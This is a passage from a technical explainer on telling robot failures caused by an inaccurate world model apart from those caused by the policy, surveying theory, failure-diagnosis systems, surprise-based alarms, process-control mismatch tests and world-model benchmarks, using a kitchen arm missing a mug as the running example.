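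Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states, three actions and two steps. In the kitchen version, the arm starts with an empty gripper and can reach for the mug from the left, from the right or from above. The run ends with the mug either in the gripper, worth 1, or on the counter, worth 0. Reaching from the left always fails, reaching from above always works, and reaching from the right works with probability $p$, which the investigator doesn't know.

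The planner compares only reaches from the left and right, and it chooses left if they tie. The world model predicts that every reach will fail, so the two options tie, the arm reaches from the left, and the mug stays on the counter. This happens in every run.

The total loss is 1, because a reach from above would always have worked. With the true dynamics, the planner would choose the reach from the right whenever $p$ is above zero, and that reach would succeed with probability $p$, so $W = p$. The rest of the loss, $A = 1 - p$, is policy error, because the planner's options never include a reach from above.

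| True success rate from the right | Policy error $A$ | Effect of the world model $W$ | The robot's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 points | 0 points | Left, miss, every time |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points | Left, miss, every time |
| 100% | 0 points | 100 points | Left, miss, every time |

Because the record is the same in all three cases, an investigator who relies on it has to give the same answer in all three. If the investigator estimates the policy error as $x$, between 0 and 1, the estimate is wrong by $x$ when the true value is 0 and by $1 - x$ when the true value is 1. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An estimate of one half minimizes the worst error. However many runs the record contains, an investigator who has to name a single faulty component can do no better than toss a coin.

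More information about the robot's software wouldn't help. The proof holds even if the investigator can read the planner's code and every parameter of the world model. It also holds for a planner that imagines a limited number of random reaches before choosing, even if the investigator can see all of them, because they all fail in this world model. With the true dynamics, such a planner would sometimes miss a good reach. If it imagines five reaches from each side and $p$ is 50%, it finds the reach from the right 97% of the time, so $W$ is 48 points instead of 50, but every split of the blame remains possible.

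The world model correctly predicted that the robot's reach from the left would fail. Its prediction error on the record and the transfer gap are both zero, yet if $p$ is 100%, repairing the world model would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. The record lacks evidence about the reach from the right, which the planner considered but the robot never tried.

A visible prediction error wouldn't be enough to locate the fault either. Suppose the world model had predicted that reaching from the left would work. The record would then show that the model was wrong, but the effect of that error would still depend on what the planner would have chosen without it and how that choice would have turned out.

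Zhu and colleagues also give a version in which the true world stays fixed, but the investigator doesn't know how often the planner would choose the good action if it had the true dynamics. Again, identical records are compatible with every split of the blame.

### Small errors with large effects

A team that can't measure $W$ can make it negligible by building a very accurate world model if the planner always picks the option with the best predicted return. Such a planner loses at most twice the largest error in those predictions.

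It doesn't work for a planner with a threshold, because that planner's loss need not shrink with the error. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the size of the prediction errors alone is not enough to calculate a limit on $W$ that falls to zero as the errors do. The team also has to know something about the planner, for example that a small change in its forecasts leads to only a small change in the return of the policy it chooses. Without such knowledge, even the sign of $W$ is uncertain, because an equally small error can instead lead the planner to the good action.

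Training a policy inside a world model can make the policy worse even when the model correctly predicts its success rate before training. Suppose a policy uses each of two grasps half the time. In reality the side grasp always works and the top grasp never does, but the world model predicts the reverse. The predicted success rate of 50% is correct, but training in this world model will shift the policy towards the top grasp and lower its real success rate.

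### What it costs to find out

The team gets the missing evidence from an oracle replacement, which means rerunning the planner with the true dynamics. $W$ is then the difference between two measured success rates.

Zhu and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If the team runs each policy $m$ times, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimate of $W$ is wrong by no more than

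$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for a task scored between 0 and 1. Measuring $W$ to within 0.10 at 95% confidence takes 958 runs per policy, or about 960. At one minute a run, that is 16 hours of robot time for each policy. Measuring it to within 0.05 takes four times as many.

The bound is conservative because it holds whatever the success rates are and allows for a third policy, which the team needs to estimate $A$. The usual normal approximation for comparing two independent success rates gives about 190 runs per policy in the worst case, though its 95% confidence is only approximate.

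$A$ is harder to measure because it depends on the best possible policy, which a robot team rarely has. The team can use the best policy it knows instead. If that policy falls 5 points short of the best possible one, this may add 5 points of error to the estimate of $A$.

The mug example allows a method that takes less work, because only one number is missing. A person can command the arm to reach from the right and count the successes. By the same kind of conservative bound, 185 tries are enough to measure $p$, and therefore $W$, to within 10 points at 95% confidence.

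Zhu and colleagues tested targeted trials of this kind in small artificial worlds. They built 400 paired cases in which the learned model and the record were the same but the true worlds differed in one action missing from the record. They correctly identified the source of the loss 50.25% of the time from the record alone and every time with the largest number of targeted trials. With that many trials, the error in their estimate of the world model's effect also fell from 0.090 to 0.019. The result near 50% was inevitable because they designed the cases to match the theorem. The useful finding is that targeted trials resolved the ambiguity even though the world models were learned from limited data.

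### Deciding when to act on the world model

For practical use, Zhu and colleagues ask whether the evidence justifies a particular change in behaviour, instead of assigning blame. A world model may be good enough to justify one change but not another. Suppose the arm's usual reach succeeds 25% of the time, and the world model predicts a success rate of 25.5% for a reach from the right and 75% for one from above. If each prediction could be off by one percentage point, switching to the reach from above would raise the success rate, but switching to the reach from the right might lower it.

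Their rule calculates

$$T = S - B - \xi,$$

where $S$ is the predicted benefit of the change, $B$ is a certified limit on how far the world model's errors could distort the comparison, and $\xi$ allows for chance variation among the imagined runs. The robot makes the change only if $T$ is above zero. Otherwise it keeps its usual behaviour, and the team collects more data if the change still looks promising. A refusal doesn't mean that the world model is wrong, only that the evidence is insufficient.

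One way to obtain $B$ is to double the worst-case bound, because the comparison involves two policies. With ten steps and a 1% transition error, $B$ is 18 points of success, so the rule would reject a predicted gain of 15 points. But if the limits hold in every state, the rule guarantees that the robot's expected return never falls below that of its usual behaviour, even after repeated replanning, although individual runs can still turn out worse.

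The test worlds had 16 states, four actions and runs of 4, 8 or 12 steps. Across 11,520 requests to change behaviour, accepting every predicted improvement did harm in 5.10% of cases, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%. In another test, systems kept updating their behaviour as they collected new data. Systems without the rule made 44 harmful updates. Systems with the rule made 10 if they spread data collection evenly and 4 if they concentrated it on the undecided choices. Zhu and colleagues report that the worst-case version can reject every change when data are scarce, and that concentrating data collection didn't help in every setting.

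They also prove that any safe and useful rule of this kind needs a minimum number of real trials. Suppose the alternative succeeds 50% of the time, and the team wants to know whether a new reach is five percentage points better or five points worse, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The team needs at least 67 real trials, or at least 1,657 if the difference is one point.

A team can reduce the number of trials per decision by testing every transition once and reusing the results. In one simulated comparison, this took 664 real trials for 200 decisions, whereas testing each decision afresh took 350,400. But that world had only eight combinations of state and action, and the researchers could try each at will, while a robot team can't place an arm and a mug in every possible state.

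When nobody can list the states, Zhu and colleagues estimate $B$ from past errors. They tried this on language-model agents that call software tools, using a fifth of the tasks to compare predicted benefits with actual ones and the rest for testing. Averaged over three benchmarks, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, completed 63.5% of tasks without a world model, 50.8% when it always accepted the world model's revisions, and 91.6% when it used the rule. The best competing rule, which relied on agreement between repeated predictions, reached 80.1%.

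An estimate based on past errors gives a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound. The weaker guarantee holds on average over all requests, and only if future tasks resemble the calibration tasks. If harmful changes make up 5% of all requests and the rule accepts 10% of requests, half of the accepted changes could be harmful. The paper is a preprint under review, and its experiments didn't include robots.

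### A robot that explores

The impossibility proof assumes that the robot does only what its planner chooses. If the arm reaches from the right in one run out of a hundred, the record will eventually contain the missing evidence, but collecting the 185 tries would take about 18,500 runs.

The exploration also has to include the relevant actions. Teams commonly add small random variations to the chosen action, but an arm that varies its reach from the left by a few millimetres will never reach from the right. To measure $W$, the record has to cover what the planner would do with the true dynamics, which the team doesn't know in advance. To measure $A$, it also has to cover actions that the planner never considers. The proof assumes that reaching from above always works, but on a real robot someone would have to discover this.

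Kearns and Singh showed that systematic exploration can succeed. Their algorithm takes the least-tried action in each unfamiliar state and treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results. They proved that either a nearly optimal policy stays among the known states or some policy has a reasonable chance of soon reaching an unknown one. The algorithm can therefore always perform well or learn something new, and the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

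Polynomial growth can still require many tries. The number of tries per action in their proof grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 16. The proof also assumes that the learner can observe the full state, and it doesn't cover environments with too many states to list. An arm with seven joints has ten million possible positions even if each joint has only ten settings, not counting the position of the mug. Zhu and colleagues handle partial observation by treating the robot's whole history as its state. This makes the mathematics valid, but a real robot will almost never have exactly the same history twice.

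The true dynamics may also change while the team collects evidence, for example because the gripper's pads wear down. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by raising the error limit by the largest possible change in the dynamics. In a ten-step task, each 1% added to the limit raises $B$ by 18 points.

Engineers usually know more than the proof assumes, though. Their training data may include human demonstrations of reaches from the right. They may also know that the mug is roughly symmetrical, so a reach from the right should do about as well as one from the left. This knowledge narrows the possible values of $p$ and therefore of $W$, but using it requires assuming that results carry over from the actions people have tried to the one they haven't. If the mug's handle points to the right, the symmetry assumption fails, and the estimate of $W$ may be badly wrong.

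## Diagnosing a failure from its record

After a miss, the kitchen arm's team usually has a video, a log of joint positions and the instruction the arm received. Engineers and programs use this record to identify what went wrong and when. It generally can't show how much a better world model would have helped, but it takes almost no effort to collect and is often the only evidence available. If the robot also stored its world model's forecasts, the team can compare them with the sensor readings that followed.

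### Programs that explain robot failures

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an early system that explains robot failures in words. The system converts images, sound and the robot's state into short descriptions, such as "pot is inside robot gripper". GPT-4, a language model, then checks the robot's subgoals in order. If the robot missed a subgoal, the system treats this as an execution failure and searches the earlier descriptions for a cause. If the robot met every subgoal and the task still failed, the system looks for a mistake in the plan. In one run, the robot reached the stove without its pot, and the system traced this to a moment eight seconds earlier when the microphone picked up something dropping. In another, the mistake was in the plan, which had the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turn on the second.

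Liu and colleagues tested the system on 30 real-world failures. Human evaluators accepted its explanations for 11 of the 16 execution failures and 11 of the 14 planning failures. Without sound, the number accepted for execution failures fell to 8. But a person produced these failures by steering the arm by remote control, so they involved no learned policy or world model. Liu and colleagues also report that the system handles low-level control failures less well, because its descriptions include objects and their relations but little about fine movement.

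Later systems learn from failures that researchers create on purpose. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) took successful demonstrations in a hand-built simulator and spoiled them in seven ways, for example by leaving the gripper open or shifting a target position. They used the resulting 49,000 image-question pairs, from 79 tasks, to train a vision-language model to explain failures.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, added faulty plans and real-robot images. They created failures from real footage by changing only the instruction, so that a recording of a successful "open the drawer" became a failed attempt at something else. Their model gives a yes-or-no answer, with written reasoning, on whether a plan is correct or whether a subtask succeeded. It judges the subtask from images taken before and after it.

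*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) also estimates when a failure began. It uses the recorded movements of the arm and gripper to find the moments when the robot switches from one action to another, then gives a general-purpose vision-language model the images from those moments and a written description of the movements.

| System | What it receives | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
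| REFLECT (Liu and colleagues) | Images, depth, sound, robot state, plan | A free-text explanation, sorted into execution or planning |
| AHA (Duan and colleagues) | Key frames from several cameras, subtask | Success or failure, with an explanation based on seven types: no grasp, slip, wrong position, wrong rotation, missing rotation, wrong order, wrong object |
| Guardian (Pacaud and colleagues) | First image and plan, or images before and after a subtask | Success or failure, with reasoning; its training data has five planning types and six execution types |
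| ProTracer (Dong and colleagues) | Video, arm and gripper movements | Success or failure, one of ten types, a starting time, an explanation and advice on avoiding a repeat |

### The missing category

None of these schemes has a category for a wrong world model. When the kitchen arm closes its gripper two centimetres left of the handle, the nearest label is a position error in AHA and ProTracer and an imprecise grasp in Guardian. The label is the same whether the policy missed a correctly located handle or the world model put the handle in the wrong place.

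The division between planning and execution doesn't identify forecast errors, because "planning" here means the list of subtasks. If that list is correct (reach for the mug, grasp it, lift it) but the arm's planner picks a bad reach because of a wrong forecast, these systems will classify the result as an execution failure.

Training on more failures of the same kind won't teach a program to recognize world-model faults. Duan and colleagues know the right label for each example because they caused the failure themselves by changing the robot's movements. To get examples of world-model faults, researchers would need runs in which they had altered the world model and left the policy unchanged.

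*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) sorts failures into classes that "describe observable behaviour, not internal causes". In 25 runs, for example, the model that controlled the robot declared the task complete before it was, but the label does not explain why.

Researchers have classified the errors of world models in generated video. *RoboGaze* (2026) lists visible faults in world-model videos of robots. It deliberately leaves out whether a real robot could carry out the motion and whether the fault would harm a policy. A team could apply such a list to the world model's forecast and one of the robot schemes to the real run, but it would still have to show that the forecast error led to the robot's failure.

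### How far to trust the verdict

The programs also make mistakes on the simpler question of whether the robot succeeded. Pacaud and colleagues report that Guardian correctly judged 77% to 86% of subtasks on three sets of real-world recordings, and that it matched or beat GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, on all three. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) then tested 13 such programs on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a program's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. Guardian scored 63%, GPT-4o 69%, and the best program, Gemini 3 Flash, 77%.

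The two sets of results use different measures, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the two models swapped rank when the recordings came from more places. All five programs built specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Specialised training had worsened the five that Navasardyan and colleagues could compare with their base models. One possible reason is that a program trained on failures that researchers created can learn to recognise traces of how they created them.

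Accuracy also depends on what an observer has to see to judge the outcome. The programs did well when the outcome was clear from which object moved, but none scored above 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success. This is a serious weakness in the case of the missed mug, because a grip and a near miss can differ by a few millimetres hidden behind the gripper.

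A program can still be useful without finding the cause of a failure. When Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check each plan and subtask and trigger another attempt, the average success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. A correct alarm is enough to trigger a retry, but choosing which component to repair requires an explanation. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes checking explanations by using a diagnosis to choose a change to the robot, then tracking how the remaining failures are distributed. If a repair aimed at one class of failure leaves that class as large as before, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

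### When the failure began

Dong and colleagues define the onset of a failure as the earliest moment when the robot leaves every path that could still complete the task and doesn't return to one, so a missed grasp followed by a successful retry doesn't count. In one of their recordings, the gripper opens too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill isn't visible until 16.4 seconds.

On recordings averaging 12 seconds, the program placed the onset to within half a second in 71% of failures. Without the movement data, this fell to 31%. Without the images, the program named the right type of failure 15% of the time, down from 73%. It therefore relied mostly on the robot's motion to time the onset and on the camera to identify the type of failure. On longer recordings, averaging 54 seconds, it placed the onset to within half a second in 40% of failures.

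The onset is still a visible event, and the fault that caused it may have occurred earlier. In the run where the world model misplaces the mug at step 3 and the gripper closes on air at step 12, the robot's first movements look sensible. An annotator would mark the onset when the arm visibly goes off course, which happens after the wrong prediction. If a robot keeps trying to grasp without making progress, the rule puts the onset when a time limit runs out, which can be long after the fault.

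### Blaming a step in language-model agents

Researchers working on language-model agents have tried the harder task of identifying the mistake that caused a failure. In these systems, several copies of a language model, each with its own role, exchange messages and use tools such as a web browser. Although the systems aren't robots, their logs are a favourable test for diagnosis from records because almost everything the agents do is already in words.

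Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. They had to decide which of several mistakes mattered, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The people who labelled robot recordings for Dong and colleagues used a rule to mark a visible event, and differed by only 50 milliseconds on average about its onset.

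Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same answers by three methods. Averaged over the dataset's two halves, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task, the results were as follows:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
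| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step that caused the failure was only 2.6 points better than guessing. All three methods almost always failed to find it in logs of 93 to 130 steps. A robot controller can run through that many steps in under three seconds.

The programs did better over many failures than on single ones. On the larger hand-built system in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A robotics team might likewise learn from a hundred unreliable diagnoses which subtask fails most often, provided that the mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction.

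Newer models have improved the scores without solving the task. *ReCast* (2026) tested the step-by-step method with three 2026 models on Who&When and on TraceElephant, a later benchmark. The models picked the right step 11% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the data. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how one error leads to others, and reports better step accuracy on both halves of Who&When than the methods it was compared with. But every method it tested was much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that part of this difference comes from the scoring, because an agent may speak many times, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

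The labels also depend on how a decisive error is defined. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they blame the earliest one. Suppose we apply this rule to the arm whose policy is off by 1.5 cm at step 4 and whose world model adds another 1.5 cm at step 9. Correcting the policy's error and everything after it produces a good grasp, so the policy gets all the blame, even though repairing only the policy would not have prevented the miss. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro, a successor dataset, have more than one acceptable answer.

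### Surprise

A stored forecast adds evidence that a video lacks. *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) defines surprise as the discrepancy between an expected observation and the actual one. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the world model gave to what happened. If the model predicts the handle's position as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the camera then shows it at $x$, the surprise is

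$$s = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma + \text{constant}.$$

The surprise grows with the size of the error and is larger when the model was confident. If $\sigma$ was 0.5 cm, a handle 2 cm from its predicted position gives a surprise of 7.3, leaving out the constant.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on normal runs and used it to build two failure alarms. One is based on the model's uncertainty about the next observation, and the other on the difference between its prediction and what the sensors record. To set the threshold, they smooth the scores, take the highest score from each run in a separate set of normal runs, and choose a level that few of those runs exceed. This keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit as long as future normal runs resemble the calibration runs,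 which may not hold if hardware wears or a sensor drifts.

In one test, a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into a slot. Ward and colleagues caused failures by recolouring the block or by halving or removing its friction. The world model's uncertainty scores were generally higher in all these cases than in normal runs. But the world model only monitored the runs, while a separate policy chose every action, so the world model can't have caused any of the failures. The high scores showed that conditions had changed, and the same change may have made the policy fail.

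Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, treat surprise as a sign of a faulty sensor and reject the affected readings before they reach the policy. A high surprise score can therefore result from a wrong world model, a changed environment or a dirty camera lens. It is evidence that the world model contributed to the failure only if the sensors were working, the surprising prediction concerned something that mattered to the grasp, and the policy used that prediction to choose its action.

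The team can use failures it has already traced by repairing components to estimate how much weight to give surprise. Suppose high surprise came before 60% of the failures in which repairing the world model helped, and before 30% of the others. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, high surprise raises the probability that repairing the world model would help from 50% to 67%, while low surprise lowers it only to 36%.

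Alarms are also a poor guide to when a failure began. Dong and colleagues ran four runtime failure detectors over their recordings and treated the first alarm as an estimate of the onset. Three of the detectors had been trained only on successful runs, and each came within half a second of the onset in at most 1.7% of failures. The fourth, trained on labelled onsets, did so in 19%. None of the four compared a world model's forecasts with the camera images, so an alarm based on forecast error might do better. But any alarm that must sound during a run has the same difficulty, because a low threshold sets it off on slips that the robot later corrects, and a high one delays it until the damage is visible.

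### Why low surprise doesn't clear the model

Surprise covers only the actions that the robot took, so it misses a wrong forecast that made the planner reject a better reach.

Surprise can also stay low because the model's predictions are vague. With a standard deviation of 3 cm instead of 0.5 cm, a handle 2 cm from its predicted position produces a surprise of only 1.3, compared with 1.1 for a handle exactly where the model predicted. An error large enough to make the gripper miss therefore raises the surprise by only about 0.2.

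Small errors can also escape notice because the robot normally compares each prediction with the next camera image and then starts the next prediction from that image. An error of one millimetre per step may never trigger an alarm, even though it compounds over a planner's twenty-step forecast. To detect this, the team has to store the whole forecast the planner used and compare its last step with what happened.

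If the score is an average over every pixel in the image, a misplaced handle barely changes it. Ward and colleagues compare compressed codes instead of raw pixels, but a code that discards the exact edge of the handle hides the same error. They also cite evidence that some models of normal data assign high probability to abnormal observations.

If the world model was used only to train the policy, it may predict every step in the failed run's log well and still have contributed to the failure. Its harmful errors may be in the imagined runs the policy trained on, which the log doesn't include.

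### What process control can learn from a record

Operators of chemical plants have asked for decades whether poor control comes from a bad model or a badly tuned controller. Many plants use model predictive control, with valve movements as the actions. A bad model corresponds to simulator error, and bad tuning, such as a setting that makes the controller respond too weakly, corresponds to policy error.

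*Assessment of Control Loop Performance* (Harris, 1989) shows how to estimate a control loop's room for improvement from ordinary records. The method relies on the delay in every process. If a heater takes two time steps to affect a tank's temperature, no controller can remove the effect of a disturbance during those two steps, but the best possible controller would remove all of it after that.

An engineer first fits a time-series model to the recorded temperature, which expresses each deviation from the target as a sum of recent random shocks. For example, the fit might be

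$$y_t = e_t + 0.8e_{t-1} + 0.6e_{t-2} + 0.4e_{t-3} + 0.2e_{t-4},$$

where $y_t$ is the deviation and $e_t$ is the new shock at time $t$, with a variance of 1. The variance of the temperature is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 2.20. The first two terms are beyond any controller's reach, and they contribute $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. This is the minimum variance. Its ratio to the actual variance is 0.75, so even a perfect controller could remove only about a quarter of the variation.

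The calculation needs only records because it assumes a linear process with a known delay, whose behaviour doesn't change during the recording. A robot arm that makes and breaks contact with a mug doesn't reliably meet any of these assumptions. The benchmark also ignores control effort. A controller that reaches the minimum variance may move its valves violently, so a low ratio can reflect deliberate caution. And since the ratio measures the total loss, a low value can result from a bad model, bad tuning or both.

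Engineers look for errors in a model by studying its residuals, the differences between measured and predicted outputs. If the model is wrong about the effect of a valve, the residuals will tend to change when that valve moves. But controllers often move several valves together. Suppose the model of a mixing tank underestimates the effect of the hot valve and is right about the cold one. If the movements of the two valves have a correlation of 0.8, the residuals will also have a correlation of about 0.8 with the cold valve's movements, and an engineer might replace the cold valve's part of the model by mistake.

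Badwe and colleagues (2009), in *Detection of Model-Plant Mismatch in MPC Applications*, solve this with partial correlation. To test the hot valve, the engineer:

1. runs the model on the recorded valve movements and subtracts its predictions from the measured temperatures to get the residuals;
2. removes from the hot valve's movements everything that the cold valve's movements predict;
3. removes from the residuals everything that the cold valve's movements predict;
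4. correlates what remains of the two, allowing for various delays.

A clear correlation means that the model is wrong about the hot valve's effect. The engineer then removes the hot valve's part from the residuals and repeats the test for the cold valve. Only noise remains, so the correlation is close to zero, and the engineer has to replace only the faulty part of the model.

### Why feedback hides a wrong model

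The test is also difficult because the controller reacts to disturbances that nobody measures. Suppose cold water entering a tank would lower its temperature by 6 degrees. The controller turns the heater up by three units, and the temperature returns to its target. The record shows three extra units of heating and no net change in temperature. A heater that adds 2 degrees per unit would explain this, but so would a heater that adds 1.5 degrees per unit and a disturbance of only 4.5 degrees.

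In symbols, let the temperature's deviation be $y = bu + d$, where $u$ is the heating, $b$ is its true effect per unit and $d$ is the disturbance. The model uses $\hat b$ instead of $b$. If the controller keeps $y$ at zero, the residual is

$$y - \hat b u = -\hat b u.$$

The true value $b$ no longer appears. The residual correlates perfectly with the heater whether the model is right or wrong, so the correlation is not evidence of a mistake, and better control makes this problem worse.

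The engineer can recover $b$ by adding small random changes $r$, unrelated to the disturbance, to the heating. Before the controller reacts to them, these changes alter the temperature by $br$, whereas the model predicts $\hat b r$. The residual now contains $(b - \hat b)r$, so the average change in the residual per unit of $r$ gives the model's error, $b - \hat b$. If a unit of heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees and the model predicts 1.5, each added unit raises the residual by half a degree on average.

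The test disturbs the process somewhat. If unexplained variation in the residual has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the test changes the heating by 0.2 units up or down, the engineer needs about 400 independent measurements before the half-degree error is twice its standard error. Doubling the change in heating cuts this to 100. Badwe and colleagues use changes that operators make to the target temperature, and keep only the part of each valve's movement that results from those changes. If a plant's targets never change, the engineer needs to add a signal.

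A clear mismatch shows only that the simulator is wrong. How much that error affects performance is a separate question, which Badwe and colleagues study in another paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Model-Plant Mismatch on Controller Performance* (2010).

Researchers have begun to combine these methods with machine learning. *Learning Multi-Frequency Partial Correlation Graphs* (2023) proposes partial correlations at separate time scales, since a model may predict slow changes well and fast ones badly. In *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020), Son, Kim and colleagues used a neural network to learn the mismatch at each target setting and correct for it. They point out that such a network has no information about the mismatch while the process is moving between settings, which is most of the task for a robot reaching towards a mug. They also note that the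 mismatch can change.

Ward and colleagues doubt that classical residual tests suit robots, because the tests assume steady conditions and independent noise, while a robot's data are high-dimensional and depend on context. Adding a test signal to the commands is easier to transfer to robots than the full statistical method. Suppose the arm moves 0.9 cm for every centimetre that the policy commands, but the world model predicts a full centimetre. The policy watches the camera and keeps moving the arm until the gripper reaches the handle, so the final position looks right. If the team adds random variations of a few millimetres to the commands and compares the world model's errors with those variations, the comparison shows that the arm moves a tenth less than predicted. The test covers only movements close to the ones the arm already makes.

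## Testing the world model without the policy

If a team suspects that its world model is at fault, it can test the model without the policy by using open-loop replay. The team gives the model the first camera image of a recorded run and the actions the robot carried out, has it predict the rest of the run, and compares the prediction with the recording. Because the actions come from the recording, the policy can't have caused any difference between the two.

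In the recording of the missed mug, the gripper closes two centimetres left of the handle. If the world model is given the same starting image and motor commands but generates images of the gripper lifting the mug, its prediction is wrong for this run. This replay is a harder test than step-by-step surprise because each prediction builds on the one before.

Comparing a world model's prediction with a single recording can be misleading. Suppose the same commands grip a mug 60% of the time because the result depends on something the camera doesn't show, such as a wet handle. A perfect world model would also generate a successful grip 60% of the time, so it would disagree with the recording in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of comparisons. The team therefore needs either repeated runs or tasks in which the same commands nearly always have the same result.

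### Replaying real runs

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models against 335 recorded episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In 275 episodes a person steered a robot or used their own hands, and in the other 60 a trained policy controlled the robot. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, about 40% of which failed.

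Each model received the first image and the full list of actions. The researchers scored its predictions from 0 to 100 on three measures: whether each attempt ended in the right physical state, whether the arm and the objects were in the right places along the way, and whether they looked right. For the physical state, a vision-language model checked the predicted image against statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". These are the results for human-operated episodes on one robot, the AgiBot G2:

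| World model | Average of three measures, first 30 s | Average of three measures, whole episode | Physical state, first 30 s | Physical state, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

Cosmos 3 ranked second over the first 30 seconds but last over the whole episode, while IRASim rose from last to second. A team that needs two-minute forecasts therefore can't choose a model based on 30-second clips.

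The models also predicted the arm much better than the objects it handled. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm position and 45.4 for object position. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and the gap appeared in every model and every set of recordings. One would expect this if the models learn to draw the commanded movement more easily than its consequences, since the commands largely determine where the arm goes but an object moves only if the contact is right. In one prediction, the arm followed its real path closely, with a position score of 80.8, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

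The scores depend on the judge as well as the model. To check the judge, Duan and colleagues replaced 40 images of real outcomes with images from the end of the previous attempt, which showed a different result. The physical-state score should have dropped to zero, but it fell by only 68% on average. A score in the thirties may be little better than a model would get by repeating the previous attempt's result.

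GE-Sim 2.0's lead also calls for caution, because its developers had pretrained it on data from an earlier robot in the same family. On a different robot, called YAM, its lead over the next model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Scores also differed between human-operated episodes and episodes in which a policy chose the actions, with its hesitations and corrections. Ctrl-World's physical-state score was 38 on the human-operated episodes and 27 on the policy's, while IRASim's was 42 on the human-operated episodes and 62 on the policy's. The two sets may differ in other ways, but a team that wants to evaluate policies would do well to replay actions from policies.

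### Actions that should fail

In another WorldOracle recording, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the world model predicts a successful grasp. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency optimism bias and traces it to the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because teams tend to filter out failed attempts. A model trained on them can predict most of its training videos from the first image alone. If that image shows an arm next to a mug, for example, the arm usually goes on to lift the mug.

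They express the idea as a product,

$$p(\hat v \mid o_0, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o_0, a),$$

where $\hat v$ is the predicted video, $o_0$ the first image and $a$ the actions. The first factor covers what usually happens in such a scene, and the second covers what these particular actions change. If the first dominates, a command that should make the gripper miss has little effect on the video.

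To test for this, the researchers took action sequences that succeed and altered each one to fail in one of six ways: too little grip force, early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshoot. They kept the first image the same and measured the share of failures that each model preserved, meaning that the predicted video no longer showed success. The six world models that take motor commands preserved between 13% and 49% of failures.

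Further training on demonstrations from one humanoid robot, the GR-1, raised a small DreamDojo model's completion rate on normal tasks from 14% to 92% and lowered the share of failures it preserved from 49% to 23%. This fits the explanation, but a model that can hardly generate a successful grasp will also "preserve" failures by default. Yang and colleagues give that warning about Wan 2.1, a general video generator that takes text instructions. It preserved the largest share of failures, 87%, but in a pilot study its videos were often too implausible to show a recognisable success.

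A larger version of DreamDojo completed 18% of normal tasks but preserved only 13% of failures. Taken literally, these scores would mean that it showed success far more often when the actions were bad than when they were normal. More likely, the failure score partly measures how little the video changes when the actions change. That would still be a fault in the world model, but a different one from a tendency to show success regardless of the actions.

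Nobody ran the spoiled actions on a robot either. The test assumes they fail, but a slightly tilted wrist sometimes works. Still, evidence from real runs is consistent with the test's result. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared the success of policies in generated video with their success on physical robots, and found that the other world models in the comparison often overestimated success on the physical robots.

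For the kitchen arm, such a bias could explain why the policy does well in simulation and misses on the counter.

### From command to motion to contact

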